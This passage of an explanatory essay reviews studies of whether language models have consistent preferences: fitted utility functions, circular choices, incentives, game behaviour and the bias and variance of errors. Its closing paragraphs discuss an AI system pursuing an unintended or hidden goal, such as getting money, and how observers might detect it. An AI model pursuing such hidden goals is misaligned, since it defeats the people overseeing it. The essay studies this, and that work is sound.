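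Consistent versions of a person can also disagree completely about a small question. The three consistent versions of the woman with the circular pizza preferences don't all agree about any pair of toppings. If they vote, onions beat pineapple, pineapple beats mushrooms, and mushrooms beat onions, each by two votes to one, which is the circle she started with. Arbital suggests other ways to help her, such as giving her the topping she would pick if offered all three at once, or explaining the circle and asking what she would like to do about it. If her answer depended heavily on how the circle was explained, one could go back to a simpler method.

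All the versions of her would presumably still refuse a poisoned pizza. Yudkowsky expects warnings like this to survive better than positive advice. If there were an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't follow, he wouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. But before finishing the essay, he came to doubt that such rules belonged in the starting procedure.

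### Allowing a range of answers

A commenter on Gwern's post thinks Sobel asks for too much determinacy. Under a good definition of baldness, a difference of a few hairs shouldn't make one head bald and another not bald. An account of what is good for a person likewise needn't rank every pair of lives. The commenter concludes that if some well-informed versions of a man recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives are incomparable for him.

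This gives idealised people the same structure as an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose that reflection could lead Ana to value a week in the city at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, on the scale where the mountains are worth 1 and the sea 0. Each version is consistent and has a settled view of how the city compares with a 70% chance of the mountains and a 30% chance of the sea, but the three views differ. An assistant relying only on what all three versions agree on would get the same guidance as it would from the Ana described earlier, whose preferences had a gap between 0.6 and 0.8.

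The range is useful only if it is fairly narrow, which depends on how much the first three premises matter for the person and the question. They hardly matter for the poisoned glass. For the largest moral questions, Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory to discover, and expects that people will have to find the answer "by making the decision". If he is right, a person's idealised values on those questions depend partly on decisions she has not yet made, so an observer who knew everything about her today would not find them.

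## Whether more capable AI systems have more consistent preferences

Premise 1, that an ideal agent satisfies the consistency axioms, is a substantive claim only if more capable agents tend to be more consistent. Researchers can test this on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they can ask the same model thousands of questions and compare larger models with smaller ones. But a model can be consistent in one way and not in another, so the results depend on which of its answers or actions the researchers compare. The results also depend on which models they test, since companies replace their models every few months and newer ones may behave differently.

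### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 510 outcomes covered subjects such as personal finances, human well-being, politics and the rights of AI systems. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers fitted a utility function to the answers.

The method treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average. If outcomes x and y have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the probability that the model picks x is

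Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the model of Ana's donations to charity. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model then picks the best over the middle one 84% of the time, and the middle one over the worst equally often. From those two figures, an observer can predict that it will pick the best over the worst 98% of the time.

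A prediction like this can be wrong, unlike the utility function in Shah's example, which rewarded the robot for whatever it did. The 510 outcomes form 129,795 pairs, but the fitted function has only 1,020 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. If a model's answers to different pairs were unrelated, the function would predict new answers no better than a coin toss, and about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

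Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' answers fitted a utility function well, and that the fit improved with model size. They also checked for circular preferences, whether the utility of a gamble matched the average utility of its prizes, and whether a model's exchange rates between different goods were consistent with one another. These findings are direct evidence for the substantive version of premise 1, at least for models such as GPT-4o that existed in early 2025.

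The consistency measured here is agreement among a model's stated choices from a fixed list. Some of the improvement could come from larger models understanding the questions better, since a model that misreads a description will look inconsistent whatever its preferences. The models also couldn't answer that two outcomes were incomparable, so any gaps in their preferences would have been hard to detect.

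### Making one of the options better

If Ana prefers a week in the mountains to a week in a city, she should normally still prefer the mountains when her mountain hotel gets better. If she would then choose the city, her preferences are circular, because she prefers the better mountain holiday to the ordinary one, the ordinary one to the city, and the city to the better mountain holiday. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) looked for such circular preferences in language models.

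They started with 146 of Mazeika's outcomes and had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, giving a ladder of seven steps from least to most desirable. After checks by people and by another model, GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They then had each model choose between every step and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, swapping the order of the options halfway through. Each model faced 3,000 tests, one for each combination of a ladder and an unrelated statement. It passed a test if it chose each higher step at least as often as every lower one.

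The table shows the percentage of tests that each of three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed, with and without reasoning (text that a model writes for itself before it answers).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning improved consistency at every model size, but larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones. The mid-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that companies may make small models more consistent by training them on the outputs of larger ones, but they didn't test this.

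The other models don't show a clear effect of size either. Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the tests and Ministral 3B passed 58.2%, about as many as the far more capable GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Mistral Small passed 59.8% with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning and 76.0% without. Reasoning also raised Nemotron 3 Super's score slightly, from 71.9% to 74.0%, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

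When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. The failures appeared only when they compared each step with something else, so a model's choices contradicted its own ranking of the steps.

The test is harsh, though. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing one step over some statement and a 55% chance of choosing the next step up. In 20 independent trials of each, there is about a one-in-three chance that it would choose the higher step less often. GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions, passed only 10.1% of the tests, but on average a curve with no reversals accounted for 96.4% of the variation in its choices. Ajayi and colleagues reply that most models chose a given option either nearly always or nearly never, so chance can't explain most of the reversals. They also found that knowing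 a step's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices. A model can therefore score low even if its preference mostly runs in the right direction.

Consistency also varied with the subject. Models with reasoning passed 89% of the tests about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom and 43% of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but the study had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

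Three sizes of one model are also too few to show that scale makes no difference. Mazeika and colleagues may have seen a trend because their models differed more in ability. But the results count against assuming that the more capable of two current models must have the more consistent preferences.

### Asking for the same value in two ways

A model's answers can also be consistent within one kind of question but inconsistent between kinds. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by describing a user's tastes to a model and asking it to assign dollar values to flights, apartments and hotel rooms on the user's behalf.

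Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay at most $420 for a morning flight and $500 for a direct flight. The morning flight costs $300 and the direct one $350, so the user would gain $120 of value from the first and $150 from the second. If the researchers then ask how much more the direct flight could cost before the user stopped preferring it, the answer should be $30. If the model instead answers that the direct flight must become $10 cheaper to be as attractive as the morning flight, that answer favors the morning flight, while the earlier estimates favor the direct one.

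Ford and colleagues asked six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B) 300 questions each, repeating every question 15 times. They let each item have any dollar value and assumed only that paying a dollar more makes an offer a dollar worse. Even so, no model's average answers fitted a single set of values. In 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking gave answers that differed by more than chance could explain. In 2% to 13%, the answers clearly favoured different offers.

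Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Ford and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because their hotel questions followed a different pattern. Qwen had the largest hotel error but the fewest statistically clear inconsistencies, probably because its answers varied more between attempts, which makes a lasting disagreement harder to detect.

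Another test measured whether the values of successive changes add up. If changing from flight A to flight B is worth $20 to the user and changing from B to C is worth $15, then changing from A to C should be worth $35. The models failed this test less often and usually by smaller amounts, although Claude Opus 4.8 failed it in 69% of cases.

These models don't form a series from weak to strong, so the audit can't show whether more capable models are more consistent. But models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave different values for the same thing depending on the question. People do this too, as the experiment with coffee mugs showed. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't yet know whether the models are more or less consistent than the users they stand in for. The models were also judging what somebody else would pay, so the inconsistencies could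 come from their picture of the user rather than from any preferences of their own.

### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

A model whose stated choices are perfectly consistent might still not act on them elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure on four subjects: policies, and saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The fitted utility functions predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every model on every subject.

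Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome had been offered for each.

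If the models tried harder for outcomes they preferred, their work for those outcomes should have won more often. It won 51.2% of the time, ignoring ties, with a margin of error that included 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize fixed and directly urged the models to do well, their work won 76.8% of the time and was clearly better in 25 of the 28 combinations. When the model was called "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2% of the time. The prize could also matter. Work done for a prize that would fund something generally harmful won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor.

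One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe only how the models answer a certain kind of question. Another is that a model might prefer one outcome but work to the same standard for either, as a surgeon may like one patient more than another and operate equally well on both. The model also might not believe that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused, although the effects on the quality of their work were mixed or absent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models have no values, but it does show that a utility function can predict nearly all of a model's stated choices without predicting when it will try harder. This weakens premise 3, that the function is what the agent values.

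### Preferences in games with a partner

A model may also have stable preferences that show in its actions but not in its answers to questionnaires. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) inferred the preferences of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B from three games and compared them with the results of 15 questionnaires and choice tasks. Ten of these were well established, and the researchers designed the other five.

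In a public goods game, each player can keep tokens or contribute them to a shared fund. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose money if together they contribute too little. In a common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. A computer program played the model's partner in each game, and the researchers told the model which rule the program would follow.

Abels and colleagues assumed that a model values outcomes according to

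U = [θₘ((1 − θₐ)X + θₐY) − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE] / 10,

where X is its own money, Y is its partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights show how much it cares about money (θₘ), inequality (θₑ) and the environment (θᵥ), while θₐ is the share of its concern for money that goes to its partner.

Suppose the model gets back 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes, its partner gets 0.8, and nothing else matters. Contributing a token then leaves the model 0.4 tokens worse off. If θₐ is 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 before scaling, so the model should contribute. If θₐ is 0, contributing is worth −0.4, so the model should keep the token.

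Like a person, a model could also fail to contribute by mistake. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated its preferences together with how reliably it chose the better action, how much it discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one round ahead, how strongly it tended to repeat itself and how often it chose at random. This predicted new choices better than assuming the model planned perfectly.

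With no instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own money and their partner's about equal weight in the questionnaires, but almost all of that weight went to their own money in every game. They also usually gave the environment less weight in the games than in the questionnaires. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sighted planning alone can't explain it.

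The researchers also instructed the models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities. The models mostly followed them in broad outline, but not always to the same degree. When told to care only about the environment, they gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool game.

The models behaved more consistently across games than between games and questionnaires. Preferences and errors estimated in one game usually predicted a model's choices in another at least as accurately as did the assumption that it pursued its instructions perfectly. The games may therefore reveal something fairly stable that the questionnaires miss, which would help an observer learn a model's values by watching it act.

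That conclusion depends on how Abels and colleagues separate preferences from errors. They start by assuming that large departures from good planning are unlikely, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They acknowledge that their estimates don't establish a single way to separate preferences from errors. Since all three models are of similar size, the study can't show whether a more capable model's preferences would carry over better.

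### Whether decisions match stated probabilities

Models do better on consistency between the probabilities they state and the decisions they make. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave several families of language models medical cases from four clinical settings. They asked the models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient.

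If the stated probability is what the model believes, it should reflect everything the model knows about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and decides to treat 50 of them. If 20 of the treated patients and 10 of the others turn out to have it, the stated probability was right on average. But the treated patients were twice as likely to have the disease, so the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probability left out.

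The test works without assuming how bad the model considers a missed disease or an unnecessary treatment. It does require that how bad the model considers an outcome depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. If it could depend on every detail of the case, some utility function would fit any set of decisions, and no model could fail the test. Yamin and colleagues also require that the model shifts towards decisions that make more sense for a sick patient as the stated probability of illness rises.

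Savage's and Jeffrey's theorems showed that anyone observing an agent's choices needs to know something about its beliefs, so it matters whether a model's reports reveal what it believes. Yamin and colleagues found that models did not act exactly as their reported beliefs implied, but that the discrepancies were fairly small for the strongest models. This supports premise 1 in one respect, but it concerns only beliefs. A model could act on the beliefs it reports and still have cyclic preferences between outcomes.

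### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

All these studies test whether a model's answers or actions agree with each other as they would if it had coherent preferences. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a model that fails to do what its developers intended fails in the same way each time, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time, as if it were pursuing no goal.

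They measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its average squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

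They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that uses probabilities, and they normally gave each model at least 30 attempts at each question.

The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts still had more varied errors, although they were correct about as often. One critic suggested that the questions might explain this, rather than the models, because a long argument can lead plausibly to more of the possible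 answers than a short one can.

The effect of scale was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors also became more alike on easy questions, but stayed as varied or became slightly more varied on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, though this measures only people's impressions.

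Reasoning made preferences more consistent in Ajayi and colleagues' tests, while longer reasoning went with more varied errors in Hägele and colleagues' tests. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Ajayi and colleagues compared a model that reasons with the same model answering at once, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately let models reason for longer, error-incoherence usually fell slightly. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more, because averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts and doesn't change the bias. For the model that answers 7 or 13, averaging nine attempts would reduce the variance from 9 to 1.

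An observer who assumes that errors cancel out can infer that a model is aiming at 10 if its varied answers average 10. She would wrongly conclude that a model aiming at 10 but always answering 13 is aiming at 13. Varied errors can therefore make an agent's goal easier to identify than consistent errors, as long as the observer has enough answers to average.

Critics objected that varied errors don't show the absence of a goal. A chess program that loses one game in a hundred, each time through a different blunder, clearly still has the goal of winning. The measure depends only on the proportions of variance and bias in the errors, so an almost perfect model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, moving unpredictably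 is the best way to win. The critics also pointed out that a weak model may get the same question wrong every time because it lacks the ability to answer it, not because it has a different goal.

In response, Hägele and colleagues revised their account to clarify that they measure only the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes or how consistent it is when it succeeds. They accepted the point about the broken model but maintained that the measure is relevant to the danger of an AI system pursuing a goal nobody intended. Such a system should produce the same unwanted outcome repeatedly, which would show up as bias. A system whose failures are mostly variance is therefore less likely to be pursuing an unintended goal across many attempts. They made an exception for a goal that developers reward by mistake during training, which a capable system could pursue very consistently.

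The reply is reasonable for goals that affect the task on which researchers measure errors. A model with a hidden goal of getting money would have no reason to repeat the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, so its chemistry errors could vary as much as any other model's. To detect this goal, an observer would have to watch the model in situations where it could get money.
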